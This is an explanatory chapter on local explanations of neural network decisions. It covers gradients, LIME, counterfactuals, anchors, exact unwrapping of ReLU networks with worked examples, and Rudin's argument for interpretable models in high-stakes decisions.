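# Instance-based explanations of neural network decisions

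## What does it mean to explain a single prediction?

An instance-based explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave its output for one particular input. A bank's model turns down one applicant, or a hospital's model reads one scan as a tumour, and somebody wants to know what it was about that application or that scan. Many papers use the name "local explanation" for the same thing. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, for instance by ranking the features that matter most on average. (The "instance" in the name has no connection with instance-based learning, the family of methods, such as nearest neighbours, that classify a new case by looking up similar stored ones.)

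The models discussed here are mostly deep neural networks, the kind that recognise images, translate text and run chatbots. Researchers have built many tools for explaining individual decisions made by these networks, and much of this work uses the derivative from school calculus.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of classifying pictures of cats and dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, because each pixel needs one number each for red, green and blue. The task is to find a function that maps these numbers well to a label, say 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Each component of the input is called a feature. The features are pixel values in a photograph, tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and columns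 in a table of loan applicants.

The network computes its output in layers of units that all do the same small calculation. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A popular choice in deep networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

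Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) work through a made-up example in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, a text for high-school seniors. Their "human" unit receives 0.17 for paws, 0.98 for two legs and 0.76 for hair on the head, with weights of 0.2, 12.7 and 10. The weighted sum is 0.034 + 12.446 + 7.6, or 20.08. Adding the bias of −9 gives 11.08, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The "dog" unit receives the same inputs but gives paws a weight of 18 and the other two a weight of 0.05 each. Its weighted sum is 3.15, and its bias of −5 makes the total negative, so the ReLU outputs 0. Donner and colleagues warn that this is a caricature, because the units of a real network respond to far finer patterns than paws and hair, and nobody specifies those patterns in advance.

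Individual predictions need their own explanations because the ReLU bends at zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, as Hanada shows, so without an activation function a hundred layers would be equivalent to one. Such a model would be easy to explain, since each feature would change the output in the same direction and at the same rate for every input. With the ReLU, different inputs activate different units, so the same feature can play different roles in different pictures.

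At the end of the network stands one number for each class, the class score. The other common name is "logit", which *Machine Learning* (2025) traces to the logistic function of logistic regression. A formula named softmax then turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

A score of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises both scores equally raises the score for "dog" without changing its probability. It therefore has to be clear whether an explanation is of the score or the probability, and the literature is divided on which to explain.

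### The input gradient

The input gradient lists the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. We can compute it by hand for a toy network with two features, x₁ and x₂. Its two hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), and its class score is 3h₁ + 5h₂.

For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the unit h₁ outputs 1. The unit h₂ computes −2 and outputs 0, so the score is 3. Because only h₁ is switched on, a small increase in x₁ raises the score at a rate of 3 × 2 = 6, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it at a rate of 3. The input gradient is therefore (6, −3).

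At the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, both units are on, with outputs of 4 and 1, and the score is 17. The gradient is the sum of the rates through the two units, (6 + 5, −3 + 5), or (11, 2). With the same weights, feature x₂ counted against the class at one input and counts in its favour at this one, so whether x₂ helps or hurts the class depends on the input.

In a large network, software does this arithmetic by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus and keeps track of intermediate results. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, multiplying by the weights and by the slope of each activation function. For a ReLU, that slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. During training, engineers use backpropagation to find how the error depends on each weight. Carrying the same calculation back to the input gives the input gradient. A single backward pass computes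 all 30,000 rates for the photograph, whereas nudging the numbers one at a time would take 30,000 extra runs of the network. This efficiency is one reason gradients became so common in explanation methods.

### Two features that matter equally, except where they do not

The case for explaining individual predictions was made before deep learning became dominant. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) observed that the usual tools explained all the data at once. Feature selection, for instance, finds the inputs that help a classifier over the whole training set. They called this an ensemble view and asked instead for an "instance based explanation" that would show a user which features led to the answer in a particular case.

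"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" said that decision trees were the only classifiers that offered explanations of single predictions. That was a little too strong, as the paper's own review of earlier work shows. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had already explained single decisions of several kinds of model, including neural networks, by measuring how the prediction changed when they left features out.

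Their example is a classifier that uses two features, a point's horizontal and vertical position, to decide whether the point belongs to a class that fills a right-angled triangle. A feature-selection method applied to the whole data set correctly rates both features as equally important overall. But near one of the two shorter sides, the prediction depends almost entirely on one feature, because only a step across that side can change it. Near the other shorter side, it depends on the other feature. Along the hypotenuse and at the corners, it depends on both together. The overall rating is therefore wrong for a large share of the individual points.

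To capture the difference, Baehrens and colleagues defined an explanation vector. Suppose the model has two classes and computes p(x), the probability that input x belongs to the positive class. The explanation vector for a particular input x₀ is the gradient of that probability at x₀:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀)

The vector has one entry per feature. An entry is positive if a small increase in the feature would raise the probability of the positive class, and negative if it would lower it. Its absolute size measures how sensitive the probability is to that feature. The vector points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, so moving the input slightly in the opposite direction makes the negative class more likely. Where the probability is flat, all the entries are zero and the method gives no explanation.

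A second version of the definition, for several classes, differentiates the probability that the input does *not* belong to the class the model chose. This flips the signs, so a positive entry marks a feature whose increase would weaken the decision. Readers of a heatmap of these values need to know which convention it uses.

Some classifiers return only a label, with no probability to differentiate. For these, Baehrens and colleagues trained a smooth model on the labels the original classifier had assigned, and took the gradient of that model. They tested this on a set of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, where a nearest-neighbour classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The classifier made 4 mistakes on 50 test flowers. Petal size was the most important feature for both of the other species, but according to the explanations, *setosa* petals were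 too small for *versicolor* and *virginica* petals were too large. A global ranking of features would correctly put petal size at the top, but it would omit this difference between the species, which a botanist would want to know.

### Toxic substructures and the steroid exception

After the easy examples of iris flowers and triangles, the paper's most demanding test comes from drug discovery, where chemists want to avoid compounds that cause mutations in DNA. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, and Baehrens and colleagues had its results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by 142 counts of particular molecular substructures. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the remaining 4,512. The model was a Gaussian process classifier, not a neural network, but it is also a smooth nonlinear function of its inputs, so the definition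 of the explanation vector applies unchanged.

The model's area under the curve was 84%, meaning that it had an 84% chance of scoring a randomly chosen mutagenic compound higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then computed an explanation vector for each of the 4,512 test compounds.

The 142 features included ten toxicophores, substructures that earlier research had found tend to make a compound mutagenic, and five detoxicophores, which tend to cancel the effect of a toxicophore. Nobody had given the model this information. To test whether the explanations reflected it, Baehrens and colleagues averaged the entries for each feature over the test compounds and ranked all 142 features from the most toxifying to the most detoxifying. Nine of the ten toxicophores appeared near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank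 of 138, close to the highest possible mean of 140. The results held for ten further random splits of the data.

So far the explanations had only served to rebuild a global ranking, but the individual vectors proved useful for steroids, a family of molecules that shares a backbone of four fused carbon rings and includes many hormones. An epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, is one of the ten toxicophores. The model's gradient for that feature was positive for almost all the epoxide-containing compounds outside the steroid family, which means that an epoxide increased their predicted danger. For almost all the steroids with an epoxide, the gradient was just below zero, so the epoxide did not increase theirs.

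Laboratory work from 1983 had established the same exception. A chemist relying on the global ranking would have seen epoxides marked as toxic and might have dropped a harmless steroid, because the average over all compounds hides the exception. The authors also found hints of a similar immunity to a second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, which they had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature, but they described that case as less clear.

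The study shows that gradients of a well-trained model can recover known chemistry, including a local exception that nobody had written into the data. The evidence is strongest where the answer was already known, and the one new finding remained a suggestion. The gradient describes the slope of the fitted function at a molecule, but the features are counts of structures such as epoxides, which change only in whole numbers. The chemist therefore has to infer from the slope that adding a whole group would make the compound mutagenic.

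### The model's answer, right or wrong

One toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, in the middle of the list. This was traced to the data. Very few compounds contained the substructure, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn that it was dangerous, so the model gave it little weight. The low rank was therefore an accurate explanation of the model, even though it would have been wrong about the chemistry.

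Baehrens and colleagues repeatedly note that their method explains the label the algorithm returned, whether or not that label was right, so it applies to a model with a high error rate as well as to a good one. They demonstrate this on the triangle by forcing the model to be linear. A linear model cannot represent a triangle, and the explanation vectors reproduce its mistake. In another experiment, a single outlier in the training data distorts both the model and the explanations around it. It distorts the explanations more than the predictions, because a small bump changes a function's slope more than its height.

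Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, warn against reading feature attributions as causal effects. Most methods pick up associations, which have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose. Authors rarely state these assumptions. A model may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the true cause, and an explanation faithful to the model should list that feature.

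An explanation of a prediction describes what the model relied on, even if that makes little sense as a reason, and this is its main attraction for anyone who has to decide whether to trust the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. But an explanation of one of its decisions showed that the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, and an explanation of how Christianity and atheism differ in the world would have concealed it.

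### Other forms an explanation can take

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in that experiment. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum with few terms, called a local surrogate, that approximates the model's outputs for inputs close to the original. The user reads the surrogate's weights instead of the model itself. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

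LIME's weights and the explanation vector both give the user a number for each feature, or for each word or image patch that stands in for the features. Any such list is called an attribution. Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as one narrow branch of explanation, separate from explanations by example, by counterfactual and by rule, each of which provides information that a list of numbers does not.

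A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. Many counterfactuals are possible for one decision, and the ideal one changes the input as little as possible. A gradient would show only that more income helps this applicant, while the counterfactual also shows how much more would have been enough. The counterfactual also describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about somebody's beliefs, which holds whether or not the beliefs are true.

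An anchor is a rule that specifies which part of the input is enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the rest. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One anchor is having no education beyond high school, for which the model almost always predicts "no", regardless of every other feature. An anchor's precision is the share of matching cases in which the prediction stays the same, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. Unlike a list of word weights, an anchor therefore shows where it stops being valid. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports a four-word anchor for one restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. About one review in eight contains all four words, and the model calls 97% of those reviews positive.

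An explanation can also point to training examples, either those that most influenced the prediction or those that most resemble the input. For example, a doctor might compare a new scan with the earlier scans that the model treats as most similar to it.

The forms can give different accounts of a single decision without contradicting one another. Suppose an applicant has an income far below the bank's threshold and a recent default. The counterfactual may involve only income, if a high enough income would outweigh the default. The anchor may be the default alone, if the model refuses almost everyone with a recent default. Both accounts are true of the model, but the applicant would respond differently to each.

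### Who asks

Which form of explanation is useful depends on who wants it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide these people into four groups. Developers want to find and repair faults, and they know the technology better than the field of application. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know the field better than the technology and have to decide whether to act on an output. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, check a system for fairness, robustness and compliance with regulations. People affected by a decision, such as patients and customers, may want to understand or contest it. One person can belong to several groups, as a developer does during an internal audit.

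According to Wachter and colleagues, a person affected by a decision may want to know why it went against her, to find grounds for challenging it, or to learn what she would have to change to get a different result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires her to understand the system's inner logic. Whether she has a legal claim to any of this is a separate dispute. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that auditors and regulators may demand rigorous, formal documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. A single heatmap is unlikely to satisfy both groups.

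Dhar and colleagues assign global methods mainly to developers and validators, who care about a model's general behaviour, and local methods mainly to operators and affected people, who care about one case. But when Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), none reported using global methods in a deployed system. Local explanations were in use, but mostly by the engineers who had built the models, to check and debug them before release. The people affected by the models' decisions rarely saw these explanations.

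The interviews are several years old, but researchers still rely on the finding. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites it as the general picture across domains. The paper also cites a result by Kaur and colleagues that data scientists, the group best equipped to read these explanations, often trust them too much and misuse the tools.

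## Why are deep networks hard to explain, and can they be unwrapped exactly?

LIME explains a model from the outside, by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. With a neural network, we can also look inside, because anyone who has the weights can read them and the arithmetic that connects them is simple. For ReLU networks, we can work out the reasons for a decision exactly this way, although the result is less helpful than it sounds.

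### Secret boxes and complicated ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that "black box" can mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could follow it if the company published the formula. Deep networks are often public but too complicated to comprehend. For example, anyone can download the weights of the Llama 3 language models, but nobody can tell from reading them why a model chose a particular word.

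Deep networks are hard to explain because of how their weights combine. For example, a credit-risk network with 35 features, four hidden layers of 40 units each and one output has 6,240 weights, few enough to print. To find out what one feature does to the score, we have to follow it along every route through the network. Each route passes through one unit in each hidden layer, so a single feature has 40⁴, or 2.56 million, routes. A route contributes the product of the five weights along it, but only if all four units on it are on, which also depends on the other 34 features. So even though we can read every weight, we can't get a short account of the feature's effect from them.

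### One exact formula per region

For any one input, each unit is either on or off, and the network becomes much simpler. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on this fact. Two of its five authors worked at the bank Wells Fargo, where a model that decides on loans has to satisfy examiners as well as predict well.

The method starts by running the input through the network and writing down a 1 for every hidden unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This list is the activation pattern. Once we know it, we can replace the ReLU with a multiplication by 1 for each unit that is on and by 0 for each unit that is off. For each layer, we can put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D. A network with two hidden layers then computes

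u = D₁(W₁x + b₁)

v = D₂(W₂u + b₂)

score = w₃v + b₃

Here x is the input, u and v are the outputs of the two hidden layers, W₁, W₂ and w₃ hold the weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ hold the biases. Substituting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives

score = (w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (w₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + w₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

The first bracket gives one weight per feature and the second gives a single constant. The local linear model is the weighted sum of the features plus this constant. Each further hidden layer only adds a weight matrix and an on/off matrix to the product.

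The formula holds for every input with the same activation pattern, and the set of these inputs is the activation region. Its borders are flat. A first-layer unit switches between on and off where a weighted sum of the features equals zero, which is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more. Between those borders, the input to each second-layer unit is also a weighted sum of the features, so that unit's border is flat too, and the same holds for later layers. An activation region is therefore a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The regions do not overlap, and together they cover the whole input space.

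The coefficients of a linear formula are its slopes, so the local coefficients of a ReLU network are its input gradient, which one backward pass computes. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also derives this result. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the gradient (6, −3) gave the coefficients of the local linear model, and the constant happened to be zero.

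Unlike LIME's surrogate, the formula reproduces the network's output exactly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) tested the same masked product on small networks trained on data about iris flowers, wheat kernels, spam and health surveys, and on a convolutional network trained on images of digits and clothing. The product matched every prediction the networks made. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) extended unwrapping to other architectures, including graph neural networks.

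### A network small enough to check

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the regions with a toy network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and hidden layers of two and four units. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU((−x₁ + x₂)/√2)

u₂ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2)

and the second layer computes

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂/4 − 0.3)

v₂ = ReLU(u₁/2 + u₂/3 − 0.3)

v₃ = ReLU(u₁/3 + u₂/2 − 0.3)

v₄ = ReLU(u₁/4 + u₂ − 0.3)

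The paper gives no output weights for this network, so we set all four to 1 and the output bias to 0 to keep the arithmetic short. The score is then v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄.

The two first-layer units cut the square of possible inputs along its diagonals into four triangles. In the top triangle both units are on, and the borders of the four second-layer units divide it into 11 regions. In the left triangle only u₁ is on, in the right triangle only u₂, and each of these splits into five strips. In the bottom triangle both units are off, so the score is 0 everywhere. That makes 22 regions. Six units could produce 64 on/off patterns, but most never occur. For instance, in the left triangle v₁ comes on at a lower value of u₁ than v₃ does, so no input there can switch on v₃ without v₁.

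The input (0.2, 0.8) lies in the top triangle. For this input, the first layer outputs u₁ = 0.6/√2 = 0.424 and u₂ = 1/√2 = 0.707. The second layer outputs 0.301, 0.148, 0.195 and 0.513, so all six units are on and the score is 1.157.

To get the local formula, we add up the four second-layer formulas without their ReLUs. The weights on u₁ sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.083, the weights on u₂ sum to the same number, and the biases sum to −1.2. The score is therefore 2.083(u₁ + u₂) − 1.2. In u₁ + u₂ the terms with x₁ cancel, which leaves √2·x₂, and the formula becomes

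score = 2.946x₂ − 1.2

At x₂ = 0.8 this gives 1.157, the same as the forward pass. Within this region x₁ has no effect on the score.

The input (−0.8, 0.2) lies in the left triangle. Here u₁ is 0.707 and u₂ is off. The second layer computes 0.407 and 0.054 for its first two units and negative numbers for the other two, which therefore output 0. The score is 0.461. Only v₁ and v₂ contribute, so the local formula is 1.5u₁ − 0.6, or

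score = −1.061x₁ + 1.061x₂ − 0.6

which gives 0.461 again. At this input x₁ matters as much as x₂ and works against the score, while at the other input it did not matter at all. Both statements are exact.

### Why an exact formula can still fail to explain

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the goal of explanation as translating information about a network into statements that people can understand. A local linear model is information about the network, but whether people can understand it depends on how many such models there are, how much they differ, and what each leaves out.

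The number of regions can grow as k to the power dL, for d features and L hidden layers of k units each. For the credit-risk network, with 35 features and four layers of 40 units, that number has more than 200 digits. The true limit is lower, because 160 hidden units have at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, on/off patterns. Barua and colleagues consider a complete list of regions impractical for anything beyond very small networks, so they compute the formula only for the input being explained. Sudjianto and colleagues use only the regions that contain at least one training case. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) develops a theory of how densely the regions lie around real data.

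Even the regions that contain data are too many to read. Sudjianto and colleagues trained the credit-risk network on about 7,900 cases from a public data set of FICO, the credit-scoring company, and found 7,423 regions, so almost every applicant had a separate formula. In 98.2% of the regions, all the training cases had the same outcome, often because there was only one case. The training data give no evidence about what separates good from bad loans inside such a region, and Sudjianto and colleagues call the reliability of these formulas questionable. Each formula still describes exactly what the network computes in its region, but it is doubtful that the data justify that computation.

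A formula that works in one region may also be useless in the others. Another of their networks was trained to separate two noisy concentric circles of points. Its largest region held 62 training points, on which the local formula had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.74. Applied to all the training points, the same formula scored 0.498, no better than guessing. The formula describes only a short piece of the circular boundary, so it doesn't show a reader that the whole boundary is a circle.

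The coefficients can also change abruptly. In the toy network, when the input moves from (−0.8, 0.2) towards the upper right and crosses the diagonal at (−0.5, 0.5), unit u₂ turns on and the coefficients change from (−1.061, 1.061) to (−0.648, 1.473). The score stays continuous because both formulas give 0.461 at the border. Two applicants with almost identical data and scores can therefore receive noticeably different explanations, both correct. A later section covers how far one formula can guide a user who wants to change the input.

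Finally, an exact formula can hide effects that cancel out. At (0.2, 0.8) in the toy network, the coefficient of x₁ is zero because an increase in x₁ lowers the score through u₁ at a rate of 1.473 and raises it through u₂ at the same rate. The zero is correct for the total effect, but it misleadingly suggests that the network doesn't use x₁. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) criticise unwrapping for this reason in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. In their small example, the input (1, 4) gets a score of 3. One route through the network contributes −x₁ + x₂, which is 3, another contributes −x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is −1, and a constant adds 1. When these are added to give the exact local formula, −2x₁ + 5, x₂ cancels out.

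Lim and colleagues instead select the routes that favour the chosen class. In the example, they keep the first route, which shows x₂ as evidence for the positive class. This is easier to understand, and for an image it can separate, say, a fox's ears from its eyes. But the selected route and the constant add up to 4, while the network's score was 3, so the explanation loses the exactness that made unwrapping attractive.

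### Merging the regions

Sudjianto and colleagues reduce the large number of formulas by merging them. Their algorithm represents each region by the average of its training cases and links it to its nearest neighbours. It then repeatedly joins linked regions whose coefficients and constants are similar, until a chosen number of clusters remains. It merges any cluster with too few cases (they give 30 as an example threshold) into the nearest large one. Finally, it discards the old coefficients and fits a new linear or logistic regression to the cases in each cluster.

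They repeated the whole procedure 100 times on four data sets. The region counts in the table come from one trained network per data set, and the other columns are averages over the repetitions. Lower error and higher AUC are better.

| Data | Regions with training cases | Formulas after merging | Network, test data | Merged model, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave, one feature | 64 | 10.3 | error 0.0486 | error 0.0721 |
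| Two concentric circles | 530 | 9.4 | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 155 | 4.0 | error 0.0074 | error 0.0079 |
| FICO credit risk | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.805 |

Merging lowered accuracy where the true pattern is curved, as with the wave and the circles, but not on the credit data. In the credit run described in detail, the 7,423 regions merged into a single logistic regression, and the paper concludes that a deep network was unnecessarily complicated for this problem.

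The main case study uses data on a million home loans, about 1% of which ended in default. A network with only two hidden layers of five units was trained on a sample with equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. It had 62 regions, 14 of which held a single case or a single outcome. Merging reduced them to three groups of borrowers. In the largest, with 85% of the loans, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house mattered most. In the second, where 90% defaulted, the most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the third, a small group of mostly safe loans, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. A credit officer can check each of these patterns against experience, which is what banks mean by asking whether a model is conceptually sound.

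The AUC on test data rose from 0.8316 to 0.8388. This gain is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports a test AUC of 0.8429 for the original network, which would make the change a small loss. Applied to all the training loans, the formula for the largest group alone reached an AUC of 0.854, while the three formulas together reached 0.853, so one logistic regression would have been enough to rank the loans.

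The merged model is no longer an exact account of the network, because its coefficients come from a new fit to the data. A bank that replaces its network with the merged model can read the reasons for its decisions directly from the coefficients. If it keeps using the network and shows customers the merged coefficients, the explanation is only an approximation, like LIME's. The new fit also provides standard errors and p-values, which the paper presents as an advantage, but they probably overstate the certainty because the same data determined the borders of the groups.

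More recently, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) also used grouping in *REALM*, again because exact regions are too numerous and nearly specific to single cases. They first train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate the deep one. They then sort the wide network's activation patterns into clusters, called regimes, and fit one linear model to each. Another linear model, the explanatory gate, predicts from the features which regime a case belongs to, so the user can see why a case falls under one formula and not another. But they used 150 regimes for California house prices, and with that many the gate recovered the regime assignments much less accurately than on their other data sets.

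### Networks that are not piecewise linear

Unwrapping works because each ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and that factor stays fixed throughout a region. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have no such regions. Their attention layers mix information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens, so the network multiplies one function of the input by another. Their normalisation layers divide values by a measure of their size. Many transformers also use activation functions such as Swish, x·sigmoid(x), which curve smoothly instead of bending only at zero. The slopes therefore change from one input to the next, and in general no linear formula is exact across even a small neighbourhood of an input.

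One can still write a linear formula for a single prompt. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) runs the model on the prompt, records the attention proportions, the divisors and the nonlinear part of each activation function, and treats them as constants. The remaining computation is linear in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. He did this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other model families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The formula reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit.

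This result is weaker than it appears, because Golden's formula reproduces a transformer's output for a given input but does not describe how the output responds to small changes in that input. For example, the function x² equals 9 at x = 3. If we write it as x·x and freeze the first factor at 3, we get the linear formula 3x, which also gives 9 at that point. But the slope of x² there is 6, not 3, so at x = 3.1 the function is 9.61 and the frozen formula gives 9.3. A ReLU network does not have this problem, because the formula that reproduces its output also describes small changes. Golden writes that his formula for a transformer would be extremely different even a short distance away, though he adds that this matters less for language, where a prompt can change only by whole tokens.

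We also have to choose what to freeze. We can write the product of 2 and 5 as 2 times the second number or as 5 times the first. Both formulas give exactly 10, but each credits a different factor with the whole result. Freezing the attention proportions credits the information that the tokens supply and ignores their effect on where the attention goes. Reproducing the output exactly therefore does not show which explanation is right, a problem that unwrapping ReLU networks does not have.

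In 2026, researchers have frozen the same components on purpose. When one factor of a product can be frozen, the product's gradient has two parts. In the example, the slope of 6 is the sum of 3 from the frozen formula and 3 from the change in the factor that was frozen. *DAVE* (2026) splits the gradient of a vision transformer in this way, discards the part from changes in the internal factors, and averages the rest over a set of altered inputs to get a steadier heatmap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) freezes normalisation, attention and activation terms to trace the internal components of language models.

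The frozen formula is also too large for a person to read. In the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each embedding and the output vector have 3,072 entries, so every token of the prompt gets a matrix of about 9.4 million coefficients. Golden compresses the matrices into a readable but inexact summary by extracting the few directions that account for most of their effect and looking up the nearest words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", he found words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most", the model's likeliest next word, on the output side. Some of the other words had no clear connection with the prompt.

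### Models that need no unwrapping

Because black boxes are hard to explain, Rudin takes the more radical position that for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment, people should stop explaining them and use inherently interpretable models instead. These models are simple enough for people to follow directly, like a short list of rules or a scoring sheet with a few whole-number points.

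She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it completely would be the same function and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. This argument applies only partly to unwrapping, because the formula for one applicant is short and exact even though the whole network is neither short nor readable. That formula may satisfy the applicant, but it does not satisfy an examiner who has to approve the whole network, since the 7,423 formulas together are equivalent to the network and too many for anyone to read.

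Her other main argument is that complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones. She compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information, with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from court data in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A longer questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

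Rudin also bases the claim on her own experience. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again. She limits the claim to structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a meaning of their own. The work of Sudjianto and colleagues supports her on this kind of data. They set out to explain two credit networks and found that something close to a single logistic regression performed as well as each network.

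Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, moved closer to her view a year later. They recommend constraining a model from the start to use few features, add up their separate effects where possible, and respect expert knowledge, for instance that a better credit score should never raise the predicted risk. A penalty on large weights cut their network for the two circles from hundreds of formulas to a little over ten. They still gave such sparse networks only two and a half stars out of four for global interpretability, compared with four for local. They were partly motivated by regulation. In August 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, told its examiners to check whether banks consider explainability when they rate their AI models.

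Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. Somebody has to decide what counts as interpretable in each field, and finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute. She also acknowledges that a company can charge for a secret formula but not for three published rules. The strongest objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate, and the results of Cheng and colleagues partly support it. Their regime model was the best of the interpretable models they tested, but it was less accurate than the original network on two data sets. On hourly bike rentals in Washington, it had a typical error of 142 bikes, compared with 203 for a plain linear model and about 89 for both the network and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. On California house prices, its error was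 18% larger than the network's.

Rudin would answer that a comparison on a fixed data set leaves out the step in which an analyst reads the simple model and improves the features. That may well be right for the bike data, because commuters probably cause a rush-hour peak only on working days. A model that adds separate effects of hour and weekday can't represent this pattern until someone supplies a feature that combines them. Nobody has shown that such improvements would close the whole gap.

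Rudin's argument is much weaker for images and text, because a single pixel or token has little meaning on its own and nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a letter. She acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, and hopes that designers can build some interpretability into the networks. When Cheng and colleagues applied their method to pictures, accuracy suffered less, but the linear formulas ran on features that a convolutional network had learned instead of on pixels. A user who reads that feature 613 assigns a handwritten digit to regime 1 therefore still has to find out what feature 613 represents.

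Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to publish the accuracy of interpretable models for the same task. That figure would have weakened the case for using the network on the FICO data and strengthened it on the bike rental data.

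## What does the gradient of a prediction tell us?

Simple rules cannot yet replace deep networks for images and text, so people need another way to find out what a prediction depends on. The method that needs the least computation is to find which small changes to the input would change the output most. The input gradient gives these exactly in one backward pass. But most people want to know something slightly different, such as which parts of a photograph the network relied on, and the gradient can be misleading about that.

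### From weights to a saliency map

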